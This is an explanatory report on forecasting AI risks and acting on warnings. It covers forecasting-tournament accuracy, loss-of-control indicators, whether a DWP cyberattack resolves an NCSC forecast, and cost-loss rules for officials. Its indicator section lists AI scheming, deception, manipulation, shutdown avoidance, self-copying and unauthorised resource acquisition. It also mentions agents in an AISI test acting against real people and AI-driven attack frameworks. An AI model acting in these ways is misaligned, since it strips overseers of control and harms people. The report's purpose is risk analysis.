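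The table gives the median estimates for AI from a summary that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
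| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' probabilities of human extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200, but humanity's survival until then would barely help us choose between them. Both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive, so survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.0002 to 1.

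Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed few minds. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on distant events, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. As support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same pattern could arise if those people expected the danger to come late.

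By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

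| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score.

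The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they had not underestimated technology in general. The median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and experts by a factor of 60.

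Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

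The no-change rule did well, FRI explains, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster will score very well until the first disaster, so it is no use for deciding whether to issue a warning.

FRI also checked whether people's scores on the near-term questions correlated with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official therefore can't use these scores to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

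Near-term skill may still matter for long-run forecasting, because the participant groups were so similar in accuracy that any relation would have been hard to detect, and many of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournaments use carefully defined questions, whereas real problems are messier. Someone who is good at forecasting a test score may not be good at forecasting what people will do with a system that achieves it.

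The near-term results are more useful for correcting the assumptions behind an estimate. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked how estimates would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here means AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. Among those who replied, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

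If the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, their own answers imply that their 0.225% estimate was too low. But even certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would have raised it only to 1%, half the experts' original 2%. The two groups must also have disagreed about how dangerous such an AI would be, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

### Predicting other forecasters' answers

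FRI used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the groups' actual answers scored best.

In reciprocal scoring, two skilled groups predict each other's median forecast without conferring. This is meant to give each group a reason to work out what a careful person would conclude from the evidence. But the method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which is a good substitute for accuracy only if those opinions are accurate. If everybody shared a mistake, both groups would still score very well.

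Among both superforecasters and AI experts, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by AI before 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

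This may be partly because people assume others think as they do. Someone who gives 20% and expects similar answers from others will do badly when the groups' medians are 0.38% and 3%. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' forecasts. But this can't fully explain the result, because the top scorers' own estimates of extinction risk were below both medians, and they seem to have known that most people were more worried than they were.

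Hadshar and FRI report some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make better short-range forecasts, but it isn't clear whether this is true of forecasts decades ahead. They also found that superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may just have known their colleagues well.

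For an advisory about AI and the power grid, reciprocal scoring would be most useful for checking whether the issuer understands the disagreement. If the issuer expects grid engineers to say 5%, but their median is 0.2%, one of them knows something the other doesn't. The issuer should find out which before publishing.

### Whether the numbers fit together

A coherence check tests whether a set of estimates can all be right. For example, the chance of an AI system attacking a power grid within two years can't be lower than the chance within one year, or higher than the chance of a grid attack from any source in the same two years. An issuer can run such checks in an afternoon.

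Forecasters in FRI's tournament estimated the total risk of extinction separately from the risk from each cause, so their answers can be checked for consistency. The superforecasters' medians by 2050 were 0.03% for AI, 0.01% for nuclear weapons and 0.0014% for natural causes other than disease. These add up to only about 0.05% even when their biological risk for the whole period to 2100 is included. Yet their median for extinction from any cause by 2050 was 0.3%, more than five times as much.

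The superforecasters may have allowed for causes that nobody had listed. Or the medians may not add up even though each person's answers do. Suppose three people each assign a 3% risk to a different cause and none to the other two. The median is then zero for each cause but 3% for the total. An auditor would need the individual answers to tell whether anyone had been inconsistent.

People's spending choices can also be compared with the probabilities they give. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they gave AI the largest share of an imaginary extra $10,000. These answers can be consistent because the value of extra money depends on how much each cause already has. When FRI asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks, they gave the most to nuclear weapons and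 the second most to AI.

A question's wording can matter far more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably affected the tournament's participants less. Even a thousandfold reduction would turn an estimate of 1% into 0.001%. An issuer could test for this effect by asking half its panel for odds and half for percentages.

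Passing these coherence checks is weak evidence that an advisory is accurate, because someone who gives every AI hazard a probability of zero would also pass. Failing is more informative, because at least one of the probabilities then needs to change.

### Indicators named in advance

An indicator is an observable sign, named in advance, that should raise or lower the stated likelihood. It is useful only to the extent that it appears more often when the hazard is approaching than when it isn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous loss of control over AI is approaching. If a sign would appear 90% of the time when the danger is approaching and 80% of the time when it isn't, seeing the sign raises the probability only to 11%. If the sign would appear just 10% of the time when the danger isn't approaching, seeing it raises the probability to 50%.

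The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators for a state in which operators can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does:

- scheming, in which the system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators
- deception that leads people to believe something false
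- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- getting resources without authorisation
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training
- gradual loss of good behaviour as the system is used and updated

The institute, an American think tank, borrows from the way intelligence agencies watch for an enemy attack. In its scheme, an indicator is a behaviour that might signal trouble, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The warning levels start at Level 0, where there are no indications. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in everyday use, and Level 3 means consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm, and by Level 5 people's means of control have fundamentally failed.

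According to the institute, all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, research or real use. More examples would therefore add little, and the warning depends mostly on how often the behaviours occur and how much damage they do. The levels are not precise enough to assess either. For example, the AI agents in AISI's incident report of August 2026 acted against real people and organisations during a test. An official could put them at Level 1 because it was a test, or at Level 4 if they did measurable harm.

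The levels also don't come with probabilities, so an official can't tell how much more likely Level 5 becomes when the warning moves from Level 2 to Level 3. The scheme works best if control is lost gradually, as the institute expects, because a sudden failure could skip the middle levels. Several of the indicators also involve concealment, so a fall in reported deception might mean that AI systems had become more honest or better at hiding their deception.

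The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of extinction or another existential catastrophe from AI. The worried group estimated a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group estimated 0.12%. To find indicators that would settle the argument, the participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

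FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The gap between the groups was about 25 percentage points at the start, and they expected the answer to the best question to close only about one point of it. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so doubts about AI progress do not explain the disagreement. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about when things would go wrong, which no event before 2030 could do much to settle.

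The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent testing body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave only about a 1% chance of this happening by 2030, and if it doesn't happen, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%. An indicator like this is still worth naming because its appearance would matter so much.

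An indicator needs to be worded as carefully as the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should reconsider their assumptions if AI systems "substantially" automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figures show how hard that would be to judge. Officials would put the company about halfway to the threshold if they counted only the 26% of research tasks on which its models did most of the work, but would say it had passed the threshold long ago if they counted every task with substantial AI involvement.

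### Auditing the method

An auditor can examine how an issuer reached its number even if nobody can check the number itself. Lewis's review of the Reactor Safety Study did this in the 1970s and found that the study's error bounds were too narrow, even though there were no meltdowns to compare them with.

Sarma and colleagues want reviewers to challenge the main assumptions of the most influential models of AI progress, show how much the results change when the assumptions do, and compare the models' predictions with events as they happen. The reviewers would be independent of the companies whose future the models predict. An auditor of AISI's letter would need to see the data behind the developers' estimates, which the developers may not want to share.

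An auditor checking an advisory about an AI system attacking a power grid could first change the start date of the count and see whether the likelihood moves to another band. A stronger test would be to give the same evidence to a second team without telling it the issuer's answer. If the issuer said 10% and the second team said 1%, the evidence would not determine the figure, and the issuer should lower its confidence or publish a range. Many AI forecasts would probably fail this test. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

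Agreement between two teams would not prove an advisory right, since both might have missed the same thing. An audit is good at finding careless work, but a careful team can still be wrong about a kind of event that has never happened.

### Did the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions count?

Scoring any forecast depends on resolution, which means deciding whether the forecast event has occurred. Less than four weeks after the NCSC published its judgement about ransomware, a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that pays British pensions and benefits. Some services were offline for more than 48 hours. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that regular payments continued and that the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones.

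Burnham told MPs that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", citing the "speed and nature of the activity". This is suggestive, but conventional automated tools are fast too. The government has not identified the AI tools or who used them, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

Even if Burnham is right, an attack "enabled using AI tools" may not involve "AI-powered malware". An attack is AI-assisted if the attackers used AI at any stage, for example to write a convincing email or search for a weakness. On a strict reading, malware is AI-powered only if the malicious program itself uses an AI model while it runs, but the NCSC didn't define the phrase, which could also cover malware that AI wrote.

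Some recent attacks fall between the two. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, plan the steps of an attack, examine the results and try again. The AI may do most of the work from the attackers' own computers, without installing any AI-containing malware on the victim's network. The NCSC said the tools exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

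The forecast also requires ransomware. Public accounts describe the department taking services offline itself as a precaution, not criminals locking files for payment. Unless investigators find ransomware, the attack does not count, however much AI was involved. The same applies to the October attack in which hackers overheated supermarket fridges in France. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* includes food among the sectors the NCSC warning covers, but the fridge attack it describes was sabotage in another country.

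Eastern Eye also lists energy, transport, defence, healthcare and finance. The list is not exhaustive and does not settle whether a benefits ministry is critical infrastructure. Millions of people depend on the ministry's payments, but those continued. The disruption mainly affected websites and appointments. A resolver would have to decide whether the whole ministry counts or only the systems that make the payments.

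Readers of different news reports would also judge the forecast differently. Infosecurity Magazine linked it to financially motivated hackers. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* described repeated attacks, probably by hostile states. The Straits Times' headline, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, did not mention ransomware.

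| Version of the forecast | What it requires | Does the DWP attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | Not on the public evidence |
| Infosecurity Magazine | AI-powered malware used by financially motivated hackers | Unknown, because the attackers are unidentified |
| ITPro | Repeated AI-powered attacks, probably by hostile states | Not by itself |
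| The Straits Times' headline | An AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure | Yes, if "AI-enabled" is enough and the ministry counts |

Burnham's comparison, reported by The Straits Times, implies that November had more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, or more than six times their monthly average. Without the counts, officials can't tell whether that means seven attacks after a total of six, or 700 after 600. If investigators infer the use of AI from an attack's speed, the total also depends on how readily they do so. The rise is a reason to expect more AI-assisted attacks, but it does not even partly fulfill the ransomware forecast.

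The NCSC has the best evidence for deciding whether its forecast has come true, and it is helping the department to investigate. It also has an interest in the answer, because counting an attack would change the forecast's score from 0.72 to 0.02 if no clearer case followed. Someone else, such as a small panel of people with security clearance who had no part in the forecast, should therefore decide. The panel should agree on definitions before looking at any case. It should also be able to leave a case unresolved, since some companies may hide a ransom payment and investigators may never recover the malware.

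### One-year forecasts of human-induced earthquakes

In 2016 the US Geological Survey began publishing one-year forecasts of damaging earthquake shaking, and then let people check the results. Earthquakes had become much more common in Oklahoma and nearby states, where oil and gas companies were disposing of wastewater by pumping it deep underground. The agency's long-term hazard maps were a poor guide to this quickly changing hazard because the number of earthquakes now depended partly on how much the companies pumped. The new forecasts covered both human-induced and natural earthquakes.

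The short horizon suited a danger that could grow or shrink with companies' decisions, as many AI hazards can. It also let researchers soon compare the forecast with the year's earthquakes. Each map covered many places, so one year gave them many results to check, though these were not all independent because a single earthquake shakes many neighbouring places. If a forecast led regulators to restrict the pumping, it might turn out too high because it was based on the previous year's earthquakes.

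AISI or the NCSC could publish similar one-year forecasts for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, councils and water companies, and score them each January. Those attacks are common enough that a few years of scores would show whether the forecasts are any good. But a year without the first attack on a power grid by an AI system acting alone would be only weak evidence for a 1% forecast over a 5% forecast, favouring it by 1.042 to 1.

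## How officials should act on an advisory

Officials who receive an advisory must decide what to do while the probability is still in dispute. The usual starting point is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists developed for users of weather forecasts. For example, a fruit grower has to decide whether to pay to heat an orchard when there may be a frost.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the event happened, and the event has probability *p*. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the official pays *C* whatever happens. The measure is cheaper on average if *C* is less than *pL*, so the official should act when

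*p* > *C*/*L*.

Few measures prevent the whole loss, so *L* has to be the part the measure would avert. Suppose a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would cost Britain £10 billion, including deaths and lost output, and a £40 million programme of emergency laboratories would halve that loss. The programme would avert £5 billion, so the threshold is £40 million divided by £5 billion, or 0.8%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. If an official treats these figures as the ends of a range, the threshold falls between them.

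| Probability of the epidemic | Expected cost without the laboratories | Expected cost with them | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | £30 million | £55 million | Don't buy, by £25 million |
| 0.8% | £80 million | £80 million | Neither |
| 1.5% | £150 million | £115 million | Buy, by £35 million |

The probability has to cover the whole period that the measure gives protection. If the same £40 million bought laboratories that lasted five years, and the chance of an epidemic were 0.3% each year, the chance of at least one epidemic in those five years would be 1.5%. The programme would then be worth buying even at the lowest estimate. Officials who compare a one-year forecast with the price of something that lasts for decades will buy too little protection.

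*C* also has to include burdens on other people. If a ban on releasing certain AI models cost companies and researchers £1 billion and averted the same £5 billion, the threshold would be 20%, and no probability in the range would justify the ban.

The rule works badly for the largest harms. It treats a £10 billion loss as exactly a thousand times as bad as a £10 million loss, but a country that might never recover from a loss has reason to act at a lower probability than the rule requires. If officials put an extremely high value on preventing human extinction, the rule could justify almost any measure on a one-in-a-billion chance, including two measures that work against each other.

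### When the range straddles the threshold

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the probability is itself uncertain. The table applies four of them to the laboratories.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using the midpoint of 0.9% | Averts £45 million for £40 million | Buy |
| Expected value, using the geometric mean of 0.67% | Averts £34 million for £40 million | Don't buy |
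| Maxmin expected utility | Highest expected cost is £115 million with the laboratories, £150 million without | Buy |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret is £25 million with the laboratories, £35 million without | Buy |
| Robust decision making | The programme fails if the probability is below 0.8% | Look for a better plan |

Maximizing expected value means applying the cost-loss rule with a single probability instead of the range, and the hard part is choosing that probability. An official who thinks the right figure is either 0.3% or 1.5% should buy the laboratories if they put the chance that it is 1.5% above about 42%. Officials can't use the experts' answers to tell whether that chance is 40% or 45%.

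Under maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward in 1989, officials judge each option at the probability that makes it look worst, then choose the one that does best. Both options look worst at 1.5%, so the low estimate doesn't affect the choice, even if it is zero. One alarmed expert could get the money released by raising the top of the range, and ministries whose advisers disagreed most would tend to get the biggest budgets.

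Regret is the gap between the expected cost of the option officials chose and that of the best option at the true probability. Officials who follow minimax regret choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Their choice can depend on an option they reject. Suppose the government could also close an existing safeguard, which would save £30 million but raise the loss from an epidemic to £15 billion. At a probability of 0.3%, this would be the cheapest option, with an expected cost of £15 million, so the largest regret from buying the laboratories rises to £40 million. The largest regret from doing nothing stays at £35 million. Officials reject closing the safeguard because its largest regret is £80 million, but adding it to the list switches their choice from buying the laboratories to doing nothing.

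In robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, analysts test a plan against many combinations of assumptions, find the combinations in which it fails, and look for a plan that fails in fewer of them. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already use approaches of this kind (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). Analysts might find that the laboratories could avert anywhere from 30% to 70% of the damage, which would put the threshold at 1.3% at the low end and 0.6% at the high end. Officials would then know that the laboratories' effectiveness matters about as much as the probability of an epidemic.

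The analysts might also split the programme into two stages. Suppose the first £4 million, for training staff and signing contracts with private laboratories, would avert 15% of the loss. The threshold for this stage is 0.27%, just below the bottom of the range. The other £36 million would avert a further 35% of the loss, with a threshold of 1.03%. Officials could fund the first stage now and hold back the rest, which would leave them better off than doing nothing at every probability in the range.

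The weakness of robust decision making is that its results depend on which combinations of assumptions the analysts choose to test. If most combinations assume a high probability, the full programme will seem to fail rarely. There may also be no plan that does well across the range of probabilities, and officials would then still have to decide how much to trust the high and low ends.

### Reversible measures, triggers and studies

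When evidence is thin, officials should generally start with measures they can easily reverse, because they may soon learn something that changes their minds. For example, a government can let a £4 million contract lapse more easily than it can recover the money spent on a new building. Doing nothing can also have irreversible results. Once a company lets people download an AI model, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a two-month delay only postpones the release. Temporary measures tend to become permanent, so each one should end on a set date unless a named official renews it.

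The case for a measure that helps against many dangers depends less on the estimate for any one of them. Suppose a £1 million backup system would save a hospital £10 million in any long computer outage. If there is a 12% chance that ordinary faults or criminals will cause such an outage, the system is worth buying even if the chance of an AI-run attack is zero. Officials should look for measures like this before they spend much time arguing over the AI estimate.

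For measures that fail this test, officials can agree on a trigger, a finding that will lead to a stated action. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block action altogether. People can agree on a threshold more easily before they know who will bear the consequences of crossing it.

Officials could base the release of the remaining £36 million on a repeat, with newer models, of the laboratory trial of AI help for novices. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, forecasters would put the probability of a slightly broader kind of outbreak at 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, they would put it at 1.3%, which is above the 1.03% threshold. Officials could therefore agree now to release the money if half succeed, and to hold it after the weaker result unless other evidence arrives.

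A trigger also needs someone to judge whether events have met it, someone with the legal power to act, and money set aside. AI companies have adopted triggers, such as OpenAI's "High" level. Mengesha and colleagues object that the published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. The MP Liam Byrne complains to the prime minister, in a transcript he published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If officials can't see the evidence, the company in effect decides when the trigger applies.

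Officials should set triggers for ending a measure as well as for starting it, with a review date in case neither kind of trigger occurs. Otherwise a measure can continue for years because no one has to justify it by a set date.

Sometimes officials should pay for better information before they act. Suppose they must buy all of the £40 million laboratory programme or none of it, and they find estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% equally credible. Buying it now gains £5 million on average. A study that showed which estimate was right would be worth up to £12.5 million, because it would have a 50% chance of saving them from a £25 million loss.

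Delay quickly reduces the study's value. If waiting for it made the laboratories miss the first three months of 2028, the study would be worth only about £3 million. If they missed six months, the laboratories would no longer be worth building at either probability, and officials would have done better to build them immediately. A study is also worth nothing if no plausible finding would change the decision.

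### Preparing without a probability

Officials can ask what the government would need to be able to do in a crisis, an approach that defence and emergency planners call capability-based planning. For example, Mengesha and colleagues point out that officials could work out who would detect an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers, which agency would be in charge and what legal power would let that agency order a shutdown, without estimating how likely the event is.

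Britain's experience with pandemics supports planning for a wider range of cases. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that, like Covid-19, people could spread without symptoms. The classified assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or are estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. It can exclude an unprecedented AI hazard just because nobody has good evidence that the hazard falls within those limits.

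Mengesha and colleagues began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI-enabled concentration of power. For each kind, they collected eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They wanted variety because a lopsided set of scenarios skews the plan based on it. For example, American emergency planners once drew up a national list of capabilities using 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

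The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing an AI model already in use. Raters decide whether a capability applies to a scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether it is indispensable. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Officials can search the ratings for "no-regret" capabilities by counting the scenarios in which each one applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and avoids the worst score for side effects. They can also run a stricter search that counts only capabilities that would stop the crisis.

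So far the team has rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice and without an outside panel. In most cases, the government could use the capability in time only if it had prepared in advance. Existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis, but they were less ready for a loss of control. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could ruin the whole response.

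Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top in nearly every search. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds, a government could start work before ministers agree on how much risk to accept. But four of the five searches require the same minimum score for effectiveness, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The fifth requires the top score. In that search, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, and containing models already in use ranked first with 32%.

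Capability-based planning also requires some judgement about likelihood. Counting scenarios gives each one equal weight, so adding five similar cyberattacks would make cyber defences look more useful. The ratings also leave out what each capability costs to build. A cabinet could use them to decide what to prepare first, but it would still need some idea of how likely the crises are to decide how much to take from the health budget. The method is most useful for finding gaps that are cheap to fix, such as a crisis that no agency is responsible for. Britain could look for these through its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered all 23 of its response capabilities.

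### Who should receive a warning

A warning does little good unless it reaches someone who can act on it. *Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, divides the work among three groups. Finders, such as company staff and independent researchers, discover that a model can do something dangerous. Coordinators sort the reports and pass them to defenders, who can restrict the model, fix the weakness or prepare a response.

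Kraprayoon and colleagues propose that Congress set up the coordinating office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with 15 staff and a budget of $8 million a year. They expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year, which works out to between $8,000 and $80,000 per report. A separate working group would deal with each kind of danger, and the Energy Department might lead the one on nuclear weapons. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president.

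The system would collect reports of what models can do, so defenders might learn of a dangerous capability before anyone had used it. But it relied partly on an executive order that required companies to report test results, and Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Kraprayoon and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested voluntary agreements as a fallback, though these would work least well with companies that had something to hide.

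In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposes a federal AI risks council that would meet weekly. Its members would be technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would study recent incidents and near misses, identify the most dangerous plausible explanation, and work out what to do if it were true. It would send a classified assessment to one White House official with authority to order tests or convene an emergency response.

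Giving the decision to one named person is a good idea because a warning is then less likely to circulate without an answer. The case for the council is weaker where it relies on the signs that preceded the attacks of September 11, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. All three were disasters, so they can't show how often similar signs came to nothing. A council that looked for the most dangerous story every week would produce 52 a year, and the White House official would need a likelihood and a confidence rating for each to know which to take seriously. The companies' staff would also help judge their own products.

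The council would suit urgent cases that involve several agencies, while the coordinating office would better handle a steady flow of technical reports. Neither proposal does much to help a British water company, which needs a version of the warning that it is allowed to read.

### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the pandemic of 1918. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Tens of millions of people had received the vaccine by December, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme that month after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

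Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision for the US health department two years later. They found that the scientific advisers agreed a pandemic was possible but never told the politicians how likely they thought it was. Without that estimate, Ford and his staff had no way to compare their two options, which were to vaccinate everyone or to seem to gamble with people's lives.

The missing odds also made it hard to decide when to stop. Suppose a vaccine would kill one in a million of the people who received it and, if a pandemic came, save one in a thousand. On deaths alone, vaccination is worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic is above 0.1%. Even a sceptical adviser might have put it above that in March. But each month without new outbreaks lowered the probability, and by late summer the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without the virus spreading there. An agreed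 minimum probability would have forced the government to reconsider once the estimate fell below it.

Ford's government could also have made the vaccine without immediately injecting it. Russell Alexander, who sat on the government's immunisation advisory committee, raised the idea of stockpiling it until there was more evidence. This would have let officials wait before taking a step they couldn't undo. The objection was that influenza might spread across the country faster than nurses could vaccinate people. That was a serious argument, but it depended on how long vaccination would take and how soon doctors would notice an outbreak, and officials could have estimated both before deciding.

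### L'Aquila in 2009

In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes frightened people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, and a local technician added to the fear by making his own predictions of a larger one. On 31 March the civil protection department brought its expert commission on major risks to the city. The head of the department had told a local official by phone that the meeting was a media operation to calm the public. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, an idea with no good scientific support. Six days later an earthquake killed hundreds of people.

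In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the experts and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but shortened his sentence. Nobody could have predicted the date of the earthquake, but officials had turned "we can't predict one" into "there is no danger". Relatives of some victims said that people who would normally have left their homes after a tremor stayed indoors because of what they had heard.

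The experts could have told the public something true and useful. Suppose a run of small tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake in the coming week from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A large earthquake is still very unlikely, and emptying a city would probably cost too much. But a family can sleep at a relative's sturdier house for a few nights with little trouble, and they can make that choice only if someone tells them that the risk has risen a hundredfold.

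Assessors should finish and publish their estimate before anyone decides what effect it ought to have on the public. Officials can then explain what they will do and why. If they want people to stay calm, they can say that evacuation is unnecessary without claiming that the danger has gone.

### Britain after AISI's letter

The British government had some of the same difficulty in November 2026, although this time the pressure may have been towards alarm. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, cites an unnamed source who said that Burnham asked AISI to write down its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before MPs. A letter written to meet that request could be accurate throughout and still leave out reasons for doubt. AISI did include some, and the government published the whole letter on the day Burnham quoted it, so readers could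 check his account against it. Burnham told MPs that he did not mean "to alarm anybody".

Downing Street announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. It also promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The government intends to pass a bill that would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget had already added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

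Most of these measures are sensible under the cost-loss rule, because they would also help against ordinary criminals. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also suggested that people open a second bank account in case an attack cut off their first, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. This is sensible for a similar reason. A spare account costs most people very little, can be closed again and is useful in any bank outage, so officials hardly need to estimate the probability of an attack before recommending one.

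But AISI's letter was about AI developing faster than people can control it, and better-defended ministries would do little to address that risk. For this, Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. He told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. AISI's technical standards are the closest thing to an immediate measure, but they are voluntary. The announcement does not specify any finding that would lead the government to make them mandatory.

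Burnham wants leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. According to enikos.gr, he also told MPs that this date would be too late to agree on safeguards. At the faster rate AISI measured, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone would grow more than fivefold in 12 months. Politico's sources expected little detailed negotiation before 2027. One said Burnham's team was still working on the four principles the weekend before the hearing.

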